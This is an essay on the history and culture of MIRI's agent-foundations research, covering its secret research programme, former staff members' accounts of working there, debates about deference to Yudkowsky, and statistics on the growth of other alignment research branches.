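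MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back this work and looking for other approaches. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. At least one reader took the news to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, but a staff member explained that the cuts applied only to the directions MIRI had started in 2017.

In 2018 Soares expected secrecy to bring "a significant net speed-up". Two years later he had lost hope, partly because the work was moving too slowly. Publishing might have slowed it further. It might also have let an outside expert find a flaw in the theory sooner, although the 2016 reviews suggest that such an expert could have missed the point altogether.

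Clark had hoped the experiment would generate data, but MIRI released only a few paragraphs about the failure. It said that its largest research effort had not worked, but it did not say what it had tried.

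## 2021–2023: Former researchers describe the working culture

Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the logical induction paper, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She had published little about it until then, largely because she was afraid.

Taylor wrote her essay after Zoe Curzi published one describing harm at Leverage Research, a separate group that also had a plan for saving the world. A commentator then wrote that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things. Taylor thought this was definitely false, and compared Curzi's points one by one with her own experience.

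### Why Taylor joined, and what changed

Taylor had just finished a master's degree at Stanford when she chose MIRI over a machine-learning research job at Google. MIRI paid less, but she thought alignment mattered more than anything she would do at Google. She had already reached several of the ideas in the Sequences on her own, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and she liked people who cared about getting such questions right. At MIRI, researchers turned conversations about these questions into rigorous mathematics, which she found great fun for a time. She did some of her best work there and made many of her friends through MIRI and LessWrong. Some people already worried in 2015 that MIRI was a cult, but she didn't mind unusual beliefs if they were reasonable.

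The shared reading that may have put off other mathematicians was therefore part of what attracted Taylor. Her complaints are about what happened later, when MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI soon and she disagreed. People tried hard to change her mind, and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, others objected that a real discussion among rationalists would make it come sooner.

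Taylor took on more and more responsibility as she kept noticing ways in which other people were not good enough to solve alignment, and she came to feel that solving it was uniquely her job. This made criticism harder, because someone who thinks a few colleagues may save the world has a strong reason to protect their reputation. She worried a great deal about writing anything even slightly critical of MIRI or CFAR. She says executives also discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the organisations' "brand".

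She wrote that MIRI put less time pressure on people than Leverage did, and that she had no trouble with an overfull calendar. But she spent most of her social life inside the community, much of it on "debugging", or helping one another find and fix psychological problems. She saw both upsides and downsides in having so little separation between work and the rest of life. She also grew more distant from old friends and family, who did not understand why the work mattered so much. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI valued weekends and holidays. He may have been right, but time off is less of a break if a researcher spends it with the same people, working on self-improvement.

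In October 2017 Taylor had what she calls a psychotic break, to which she believes conditions at MIRI contributed, though others dispute its causes.

Even so, she wrote that she was "not sad" to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia. She had no reason to think either would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being. In a comment that December, she said she had really liked MIRI and CFAR in 2015 and 2016 and thought things had gone bad in 2017. She added that disillusionment might have made her overestimate the change.

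### Rarity narratives

Curzi had used the term "rarity narrative" for a group's belief that it is one of very few able to do something very important. Taylor remembered such a narrative at MIRI. The task was to develop a formal theory of values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement, and use it to build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Leaders thought they probably had less than 20 years. A small team could supposedly win because its members were "actually trying" and other people were not. Several people also said that there would have been no real chance without Yudkowsky.

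Taylor argued that such beliefs can make a group insular. A group that believes nobody else is really trying sees little point in reading what others have written, so it learns less from outsiders and from the past. As far as she knew, nobody at MIRI thought they could learn enough from Kant to read the *Critique of Pure Reason* for their research. She also argued that the social life of such a group centres on a few special people, and that members feel pressure to do things beyond their abilities, or to pretend to.

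Few mathematicians read Kant, so that example is weak. Steinhardt's and Schwarz's complaints about neglected academic work fit her argument better, although researchers who do not think they are special also overlook work in neighbouring fields.

She did not object to every rarity narrative. Small groups such as the early quantum physicists have changed history, and she thinks her own work is rare and important. She advised checking such narratives by comparing a supposedly great thinker's public output with other public sources and following the citations to see where the ideas came from, which is possible only if the output is public. In her second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*, she argued that MIRI asked a lot of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims, while withholding the information they needed to judge those claims and to judge whether the secrecy was justified.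 Her argument shows how much MIRI's supporters had to take on trust, but not that MIRI was wrong, since an organisation with truly dangerous knowledge might have to do the same.

Duncan, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2018, confirmed that CFAR also had a rarity narrative and said the narrative had bothered him. He remembered arguing with a colleague who credited the Bay Area's rationalists with perhaps 1 or even 10 per cent of the world's "agentic power".

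### Soares, Alexander and the votes

Soares, who had been Taylor's boss, wrote that he was sad about her bad experience and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt "misunderstood and/or misconstrued". In her account, he often said that "we" needed a plan for the whole future, such as using a limited AI to design nanotechnology that could create a digital copy of a human mind. He replied that the nanotechnology idea was his best concrete one at the time, though he had no great confidence in it, and that "we" meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered regular misunderstandings like this before she left. They may have added to the pressure she felt, since such a task is a much heavier burden for a dozen colleagues than for humanity as a whole.

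Soares also worried that answering a former employee's criticism might discourage other people from speaking. Taylor thanked him for saying so and linked to his reply from her essay.

Duncan was answering a different, harsher account of CFAR by a pseudonymous writer, who described staff becoming alienated from family and friends outside it. That did not match Duncan's experience at all, as his own outside relationships had grown stronger. He found other parts of the account credible. For example, he had boycotted the staff's circling sessions for several months until told that attending was part of the job. He accepted that his senior position might have protected him from pressures that junior staff felt. He also objected to treating CFAR and MIRI as one, since he had worked at both and thought their cultures were extremely different.

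Several people who had worked at CFAR or MIRI thought the comparison with Leverage was wrong. One objected that Taylor had matched habits such as debugging, which can be healthy or harmful, without comparing the harm they did. Another said CFAR's staff criticised the organisation more often than they praised it and had never had to promise silence. A senior figure at CFAR who had at first endorsed Taylor's essay agreed that Leverage sounded considerably worse in its last years. Kosoy, the co-creator of infra-Bayesianism, saw more signs of bad faith in Curzi's account than in Taylor's. Kosoy also considered MIRI's valuable public research some evidence against abuse and, from long experience in industry, questioned Taylor's comparison with normal companies. Even if MIRI was far better than Leverage, it could still have driven researchers away.

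The most influential comment came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a popular writer among rationalists. He wrote that Taylor had left out the important context that she belonged to a circle around a former head of the institute who thought MIRI, CFAR and society in general were corrupt. Alexander blamed that circle, more than MIRI, for what had happened to her. He said he did not have hard evidence for all of this, and later added that the former head disagreed. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor replied that she had already sensed people around her acting harmfully before she spoke to the former head, and that it was a relief to talk about it.

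Taylor also reported that readers' votes had put her first essay above +200 before Alexander commented. By the time she published the second, in December, the first essay's score had dropped to +61, while his comment stood at +382.

A LessWrong score is the total of votes for and against, and one person's vote can count for more than one point. The essay lost about 140 points, but the score does not show how many people that represents or why they voted as they did. Some may have thought Taylor was wrong, and others that she was honest but had left out something they needed to know. LessWrong's staff thought their voting system tended to work badly on discussions like this. With Taylor's permission, they used her December post to test a new system, described in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, which let readers rate a comment and separately say whether they agreed with it.

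The early score is evidence that LessWrong did not punish all criticism of MIRI. The later scores are ambiguous. Readers may have learned a relevant fact from Alexander, or they may have trusted a writer they admired over a former researcher describing her own life. The voters already used the forum, so the scores don't show how the argument looked to a logician thinking of applying to MIRI.

Commenters were more critical of the December post. Soares wrote that many of its claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". A MIRI employee who had never overlapped with Taylor complained that her summary did not separate what she had seen from what she had inferred. For example, Taylor had written that Soares told her the pieces needed for AGI were probably already available, and encouraged her to work out how to fit them together. Soares answered that he had not meant this was likely, and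 had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor added his correction to the post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

Taylor thought people paid much more attention to her rhetoric than to her subject. She also admitted that she wanted to protect a friend from blame, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer. Her reports of other people's words are therefore less reliable than her account of how the job felt, which no one who replied could contradict.

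### A year of research with Soares

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a later MIRI project that Kwa had joined in September 2022. Bird Concept and Raemon, who go by their LessWrong usernames, asked the questions, and three of Kwa's teammates added their own views.

The team grew to six people. Soares mentored them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. They began with what he calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. Later they tried to understand how an ideal goal-directed mind would think. They usually examined a problem, decided it was intractable or not what they wanted, and dropped it after a few days or months.

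Soares was trying to teach them deconfusion. His method starts with two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is not. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff and does not swerve. The driver feels that swerving was possible, but in a deterministic universe it was not. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". He felt fairly able to analyse a conflict once he had one, but he never learned to find a promising one and did not know how Soares did it.

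Unlike the 2016 reviewers, Kwa spent a year on the project and many hours talking with Soares, but he still did not learn this skill.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, was strongly positive about the experience and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He found Kwa's frustration at the lack of concrete problems odd, because he thought much of the skill they were there to learn was turning vague problems into concrete ones. In one attempt, he started with an agent that could replace part of its picture of the world with a more detailed one without changing what its goal meant. His teammate Peter Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led Gillen to the same problems that had led MIRI to logical induction. The attempt produced no new result,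 but it gave him more respect for the earlier work.

Gillen agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and thought communication problems with Soares had roughly halved its speed. Barnett's view fell between Gillen's and Kwa's. He thought the team had lost several months on work that Soares did not consider promising, but had also learned a view of alignment that nobody could get from MIRI's public writing. Vivek Hebbar, another member, was still excited about a direction he had started that June and did not share Kwa's complaint about concrete problems.

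Kwa described one way deference can develop without anyone asking for it. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and Kwa believed this had taught the team to express less disagreement. Kwa disagreed with Soares on many points and thought he could be persuaded on only some of them, but was too afraid to raise them all. He complained that Soares and Yudkowsky would state a surprising opinion about alignment as if it were obvious, without really explaining it.

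Secrecy made things worse. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more powerful AI. The team needed his approval to share anything he did tell them outside the project. Team members could share their own ideas, but they could hardly tell which ideas were theirs because the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's former recruiter, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable.

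Soares later said that he had been willing to fund Hebbar and his friends but reluctant to give them much of his time, and that occasional mentoring was a compromise nobody was happy with. Kwa had wanted to learn from experiments on small language models. Soares said that if he had seen a way to solve alignment like that, he would have been doing it himself.

Kwa blamed both Soares and the team's inexperience. He said the team would certainly not have done better without Soares, since learning his approach was the point of the project. Kwa planned to move to interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and to methods for controlling AI systems, because researchers in those fields find out faster whether an idea works.

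Another member of the team wrote a retrospective on the following year, agreeing with MIRI that its research was "hard and terrible" but unconvinced that everyone else's was worse. After several months of indecision, the writer focused on practical machine-learning skills, because most of the mentoring and jobs were there, and then took a job in AI security. The culture played some part in Kwa's departure, but both people also left for work with clearer problems or more openings. That supports the explanations based on the difficulty of the research and the pull of machine learning.

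### Complaints about Soares's manner

Some comments on Kwa's dialogue were about how Soares treated people. Kwa felt they distracted from his main points, so a moderator moved them to a separate post, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*.

Alex Turner, who had once tied with two MIRI researchers in an alignment competition, wrote that a conversation with Soares had felt like being bulldozed. He said it "killed my excitement for engaging with the MIRI-sphere" and damaged his enthusiasm for alignment theory. Soares later expressed regret for this and for not warning Turner about his own style beforehand, which Turner appreciated. Turner also said he had heard that many others had bad experiences talking to Soares about alignment, but he gave no names or numbers.

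KurtB, who did office work at MIRI as a contractor from September 2017 to June 2018, described angry outbursts over groceries and lunch orders. His jobs included pumping up Soares's bicycle tyres. After one went flat on the road, KurtB tried to explain that he was having trouble with the pump, but Soares snapped "Learn!" and walked out. MIRI was ready to offer KurtB a full-time job, but he left, partly because of Soares. He had found Yudkowsky neutral or friendly whenever they met.

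KurtB kept quiet for more than five years because he expected trouble, doubted that anyone would listen, and did not want to interfere with saving the world. Taylor had described a similar worry.

Soares apologised and said the stories sounded like accurate accounts of real events, with some context missing. He said the office staff had asked people to give them small tasks, and he found it frustrating when they promised to do something and then didn't. He thought he had become a little better at controlling such reactions, and he now managed far fewer people. KurtB was not fully satisfied, and worried that readers would take the calm tone of these replies as a sign of how Soares had behaved in the office.

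Kwa's team received a written guide to communicating with Soares, but only after some difficult meetings in December 2022. Gillen arrived later and appears to have known what to expect. He was also the happiest of the four speakers in the dialogue, though he may simply have been better suited to the work.

### What the accounts say about entry

Taylor and the members of Kwa's team had all been hired, so most of this testimony is about staying at MIRI, but three remarks concern joining it. Taylor thought MIRI probably would not have hired her if she had trusted her own judgement over an organisation's. This was a guess about the selection process, and MIRI's willingness to recruit Edward Kmett, who did not share all its views, is some evidence against it. KurtB would have turned the job down if someone had warned him about Soares, so MIRI's silence about the problem made it easier for him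 to join but harder to stay. Turner comes closest to being a capable outsider who was discouraged from joining, though it took a conversation with Soares to discourage Turner.

Only six researchers described working at MIRI: Taylor, for 2015 to 2017, and five of Kwa's team, for 2022 and 2023. None of them covers 2018 to 2021, although MIRI did most of its hiring for the secret projects in 2018 and 2019. They chose to write, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do that. All six also worked under Soares, so it is hard to tell how much of what they describe was MIRI's culture and how much was one manager's habits. But a researcher who wanted to do agent foundations and could not work with him had very few other places to do it.

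## 2022–2025: The dispute over deference to Yudkowsky

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he meant the pessimism. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply, summarised his post as three claims: humanity was very likely doomed, because alignment was extremely hard and nobody had a strategy that could plausibly work; people should still do whatever most improved the log odds of survival; and they should think of this as dying with dignity. The reply did not dispute the first two claims, but objected to the slogan because it sounded depressing and demotivating.

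Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. Raising p from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so both count as about the same gain in dignity. By this measure, researchers who think failure is nearly certain can still gain plenty by working, and Yudkowsky was not telling them to stop.

A MIRI staff member confirmed this in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, adding that MIRI's researchers could choose their direction without approval from either of them. A year earlier the staff member had run a survey on the chance of AI going badly. Only five MIRI researchers answered, giving estimates of 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. All five thought a bad outcome was likely, but three were far from certain, so they had not simply copied Yudkowsky's estimate.

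In June Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points. Several of the last points criticized the field itself. He wrote that almost everyone in AI safety chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He said funders could not tell good work from bad without his close supervision, which he no longer had the stamina to provide. He had tried very hard to replace himself, and took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written the list first. He thought that in a world that was going to survive, half the people going into string theory would have moved to alignment instead.

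Yudkowsky did want gifted outsiders, but he doubted that offering them $5 million each would work, because people who excel in fields with quick feedback might do no better than others without it. He also had little hope for anyone who had needed someone else's argument to notice the problem. He thought reading his list could not make someone a core researcher, because a core researcher had to be able to write it unprompted.

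By this standard, anyone who joined because Yudkowsky said so was the wrong kind of recruit. The standard was hard for newcomers to meet because Yudkowsky had been publishing these arguments for two decades, and anyone who had read them could no longer show that they would have thought of them independently. One critic could think of no other field with such a test, since nobody expects people who work on climate change to have discovered it themselves.

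### Garfinkel's case against special deference

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought the April post had alarmed people mainly because Yudkowsky wrote it, since it contained no substantial new arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022, he advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on AI risk.

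Garfinkel offered six examples. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 the Singularity Institute thought its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and was designing a programming language called Flare to build it. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement that would find a few deep insights and, without much computing power, write an AI able to rewrite itself. That AI would then transform the world very quickly. Garfinkel thought Hanson's side fitted the following decade better, since progress took huge amounts of computing power and data.

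Two more examples were about arguments that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated as much more rigorous than they were. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, based on an argument that assumed a very sudden jump in AI abilities. Later he relied on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Richard Ngo both objected that the theorem implies little about how real AI systems will behave. The sixth example was that Yudkowsky had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken his mixed record into account.

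Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and expected a full survey to look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something, and he later did. A critic pointed out that the institute had called its 2001 forecast only a guess, heavily dependent on funding. After the discussion, Garfinkel agreed that he had not properly supported his main claim, and said he might drop the example about coherence because Shah and another reader had suggested a kinder interpretation. He stood by the general pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions. He had acknowledged from the start that Yudkowsky did not ask for deference and had often warned against it.

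Ngo downvoted the essay. Ngo argued that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for anyone breaking new ground, and that most people without a mixed record had never made a big claim. Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and would trust the general direction of Yudkowsky's views over almost anyone else's for that purpose. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker is not necessarily better than others at judging probabilities.

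Shah thought the probabilities mattered a great deal to anyone who had to act now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky was 99.99 per cent certain AI would kill everyone. At that probability, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in only one world in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50 per cent. A donor who adopted the higher figure would value that work 5,000 times less than one who adopted the lower.

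But Shah agreed with Ngo about people whose job is to come up with new ideas, which includes anyone doing agent foundations. The danger for them is adopting someone's choice of problem without understanding the reasons for it. Some career advice for alignment researchers illustrates this with Bob, who asks an expert called Alice what to work on. She says "robustness", the nearest single word for a detailed picture in her head. Bob lacks that picture, so his project has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of making valuable progress. A project he understands for himself might have a 50 per cent chance, so Alice's would have to be more than 50 times as important to be the better choice. The calculation changes if Alice is there to mentor him, which in agent foundations usually meant living in Berkeley.

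### Christiano's 27 disagreements

Paul Christiano, an adviser on Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, answered *AGI Ruin* the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). It listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems had a good chance of disempowering humanity, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties. He also agreed that researchers in other fields usually pick problems just within reach, whereas people chose alignment for its importance, without anyone having made sure it could be solved. But he put the risk of losing control in this way at around 20 per cent, far below the figure Shah had heard for Yudkowsky.

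Many of the disagreements were about how research works. Christiano accepted that people might have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. He saw no sign that Yudkowsky had special expertise in how research progresses, and recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

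Christiano also denied that MIRI's failures showed alignment to be extremely hard. Very few people had tried, and he thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI had looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, and had not found one. Christiano considered this poor evidence that the idea was unworkable. If he was right, the slow progress of agent foundations reflects the small number of people working on it as much as the difficulty of the problems, and more outsiders might have made a real difference.

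Many readers welcomed Christiano's list, but some of them had kept quiet about their own disagreements. One, a mathematics graduate student, had privately written a very similar list. Yudkowsky asked why it was private, and whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. The student's main reason was the effort of turning notes into a proper post. The second was fear of looking like a self-important newcomer, since the student was moving into alignment and had a reputation to protect.

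The same student was about to teach a course on MIRI-style decision theory in Harvard's mathematics department, and had considered inviting Yudkowsky to lecture. They did not expect the theory to help with alignment, but the course seemed fun and was easy to plan. The student could enjoy the mathematics while rejecting Yudkowsky's outlook, but had not felt free to say so in public.

One commenter told Yudkowsky more bluntly that when a respected leader writes a long, angry post about everyone else's inability to do original work, people stop proposing ideas. Another thought LessWrong demanded much better arguments from people who disagreed with him than from people who agreed. A third guessed that most people stayed silent for ordinary reasons, and thought the forum was good at showing that it valued high-quality criticism. Christiano's reception only partly supports the third view, because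 he was already well known and risked little by disagreeing.

### Why Benson-Tilsen worked on decision theory

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, described his own deference in *The problem of graceful deference* in November 2025. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he said that a better theory would show what sorts of agent are possible. That would help to explain which agents stay stable when they reflect on and change themselves, which in turn would show how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he himself knew mathematics. He could then have added the longer explanation, which was also true.

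Benson-Tilsen began the essay with a different subject, the use of genetic technology in reproduction. He had noticed that people who objected to it often gave up one reason and looked for another while remaining just as uncomfortable. He suspected that they objected because others did, and made up reasons because admitting this would be awkward. He thinks it is usually right to follow society's judgement on a moral question one has not thought about, but that hiding this is harmful because listeners wrongly believe that several people have reached the same view independently.

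He thinks something similar happened among people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but thinks the group followed Yudkowsky in putting too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure", meaning that many people went wrong in the same way at once and no single person was to blame.

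Benson-Tilsen asks people to say when they are deferring and to be more open to approaches they would not pursue themselves. He does not ask them to stop deferring, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters. If someone says "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a listener can check whether Yudkowsky does think X and then argue with his reasons. Benson-Tilsen would also like people to say so if they are deferring when they claim that AGI is less than ten years away. He believes fewer people hold that view independently than it seems.

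Wei Dai, who proposed a decision theory closely related to Yudkowsky's on LessWrong, thought it strange to call Yudkowsky the best strategist. Dai listed five mistakes:

- He aimed to win by building safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race.
- He believed a small team could win that race while also taking on the extra work of making its AI safe.
- He expected faster progress than anyone achieved, even in decision theory, which was still far from solved about 16 years later.
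- He wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he did not explicitly push back.
- He concentrated on AI systems seizing power and neglected many other risks from AI.

These had seemed obvious to Dai at the time, and he had written posts and comments arguing against them. In his view, anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first.

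Benson-Tilsen answered that each of the questions would take at least a career to settle, and that he could not have settled them when he was "just a kid" starting out. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than 20 years. Benson-Tilsen said the example showed that people can defer too much even to the best available thinker, because deferring to Yudkowsky had turned out badly. He also said that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a strategy, and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose one as well.

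Dai then asked whether the deference had come from youth, human nature, or a salary from an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people naturally want to defer, because it keeps them in step with their group, but said that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. He called the question good but off-topic. He also banned Dai from his posts for misreading him, using wording he later withdrew as unfair. Dai admitted that he had partly misunderstood, but pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had written that people did not have to stop deferring to avoid the failure.

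Dai disagreed early as an insider in his old posts, and Karnofsky did so as an outsider in his 2012 critique. But noticing a mistake is easier than acting on it when others disapprove of disagreement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalled that when she doubted, in about 2017, that AGI was coming soon, someone in the community told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to think. She noted that Yudkowsky himself would "aggressively disagree" with this reasoning.

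Taylor also recalled Anna Salamon of CFAR complaining that someone's criticisms had led a person at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", which Salamon thought was bad because the community would no longer agree on its leaders. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about one-sided criticism. Both stories depend on Taylor's memory, and the speaker in the first is anonymous, but that story suggests how followers can enforce deference that their leader would reject.

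### Ten researchers and one choice

Copying can make a field less likely to make any progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten researchers each choose a research direction, and each choice has a 30 per cent chance of being fruitful. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance falls to 30 per cent, even though the average number of researchers on a fruitful direction is three in both cases.

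| How the ten choose | Chance that at least one direction is fruitful |
|---|---|
| Ten independent choices, 30% each | 97% |
| Five share one choice, five choose for themselves, 30% each | 88% |
| All ten share one choice, 30% | 30% |
| Ten independent choices, 3% each | 26% |

A few independent people make most of the difference, as the second row shows. The last row represents Ngo's argument. If the leader's judgement is ten times better than everyone else's, copying the leader's choice, with a 30 per cent chance of success, is better than making ten independent choices with a 3 per cent chance each. Much of the dispute between Dai and Benson-Tilsen is therefore about how much better Yudkowsky's judgement was. The example leaves out any benefit from working together, and some problems may need several people to make any progress.

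Declaring deference improves the odds only if someone hears the declaration, realises that many researchers are relying on one opinion, and tries something else. If nine researchers announce that they are copying the tenth and all ten carry on, the chance is still 30 per cent. The person who tries something else is more likely to be an outsider or a newcomer, so Benson-Tilsen's remedy would work best in a field that outsiders can easily enter.

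### What deference did to recruitment

Benson-Tilsen's confession is the clearest evidence that deference brought people into agent foundations. Without Yudkowsky's example he might have used his mathematics on something else, so deference may have made the field larger as well as narrower. But his is only one case, and Taylor had reached some of the same ideas on her own before she joined. Nobody seems to have asked the other researchers how they chose the field.

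The reaction to the April 2022 post shows that some readers did defer to Yudkowsky. One wrote that they considered doom the most likely outcome if Yudkowsky and MIRI did, because MIRI's reasoning seemed so good. Another said the post had helped persuade them to start working on alignment. A commenter on Christiano's list admitted being biased towards agreeing with Yudkowsky, partly because they had read more by him than by anyone else. These people already read LessWrong, and none of them mentioned agent foundations.

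There is less evidence that deference kept outsiders away. Garfinkel worried that extreme and poorly supported claims could hurt recruitment by making the community look irrational or cultish, but he gave no examples. One LessWrong user described a brother who had decided not to worry about AI because he thought Yudkowsky seemed alarmist and the community "culty". This account is second-hand and concerns the brother's interest in AI risk, and he may never have considered research.

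The comments under Benson-Tilsen's essay give a small example of how insiders judged outsiders. One reader disputed the claim that Yudkowsky was the best strategist and, when another asked for better candidates, suggested several, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for technology. A third reader, who had never heard of Gill, skimmed his Wikipedia article and called him deeply confused about AGI, but later conceded that one quotation might have lacked context. The argument was about policy, but a logician with an unfamiliar background could reasonably expect similar treatment.

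If deference to Yudkowsky was keeping researchers in agent foundations, they should have left when he despaired. In a discussion published in November 2021, someone asked him how he would redirect researchers if he could. He replied that he didn't know, and the few ideas he wanted to try himself were in machine learning. Anyone copying him would have dropped decision theory at about that point.

MIRI dropped agent foundations when it turned to policy in 2024. MIRI (2024) said in its April newsletter that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and now had more hope of an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

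That is poor evidence of deference, because the people who had lost hope were running the institute. Researchers lose their jobs when an employer changes its priorities, whether or not they agree with the reasons. People outside MIRI are a better test, and some of them stayed in the field or joined it later. Ngo took up agent foundations well after Yudkowsky had despaired of it, and Yudkowsky ran none of the small groups devoted to the field in 2025. But those who stayed may never have deferred much to him, and there is no count of people who quit because he had lost hope.

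People within the field also disagreed openly with Yudkowsky. Dai objected to almost all of Yudkowsky's strategy, and Ngo had disputed the coherence arguments before joining. Another agent foundations researcher reviewed Christiano's list for LessWrong and sided with Yudkowsky on the value of theory and the need to stop advancing AI. But the reviewer shared much of Christiano's irritation at Yudkowsky's overconfidence, and called the prediction about the Higgs boson "incredibly biased". The reviewer also expected advanced AI later than either Yudkowsky or Christiano did, and preferred to teach an AI human values rather than make it corrigible. The reviewer was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because they had their own research programme.

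## 2022–2026: Growth in other alignment research, and agent foundations after MIRI

The other branches of alignment research that developed around the community grew fast, which suggests that its habits did not repel outsiders in general.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The author listed some 70 organisations, guessed the size of each from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and assigned each to one branch of the field. These are the totals for the active groups in five of the branches.

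| Branch | What its researchers do | Groups | Full-time equivalents | Groups started in 2021 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside AI models | 10 | 122 | 10 |
| Evaluations | Test what models can and will do | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| Language-model safety | Make systems such as ChatGPT safer | 14 | 82 | 10 |
| AI control | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 2 | 11 | 2 |
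| Agent foundations | Seek precise theories of agents | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Every interpretability group on the list was less than five years old, yet together they had about 15 times as many researchers as agent foundations. That exaggerates the difference, because the author counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as interpretability researchers, though some work on other things. Without Anthropic, the ratio is still about ten to one.

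The totals for past years are less reliable. The author's model uses each organisation's present size for every year since it started, which overstates the size of the early field. A commenter who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did such research then, against about 50 in the model, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Another commenter noticed that the author had raised the figures for past years since the 2022 version, and suspected that the 2025 total was also much too low. Groups missing from the list could belong to any branch, but agent foundations would need more than a hundred unlisted researchers to catch up with interpretability.

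Conference papers give a better idea of where the newcomers came from. Researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It classed nine papers from 2019 as AI safety and 999 from 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. The researchers then searched the safety papers for authors at known safety organisations, and for thanks to those organisations or their funders. They found such a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve.

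They thought they had missed about a tenth of the links, and a language model's classification of safety papers is bound to be rough. Even so, most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the community. Only 27 of the safety papers were about agent foundations, compared with 657 on interpretability. That count is a poor measure of how much agent foundations researchers produce, because they mostly publish elsewhere. AI control, a new and busy branch, had nine papers.

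Many of these authors probably never had to deal with rationalists. A student can download a free language model, find something interesting inside it and send the result to a conference whose reviewers have never read the Sequences. Someone who wants to work on agent foundations can't avoid rationalists this way, because the open problems are on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a few people hold much of the know-how and do the hiring. Rationalists' habits could therefore have done real damage to agent foundations while making little difference to interpretability.

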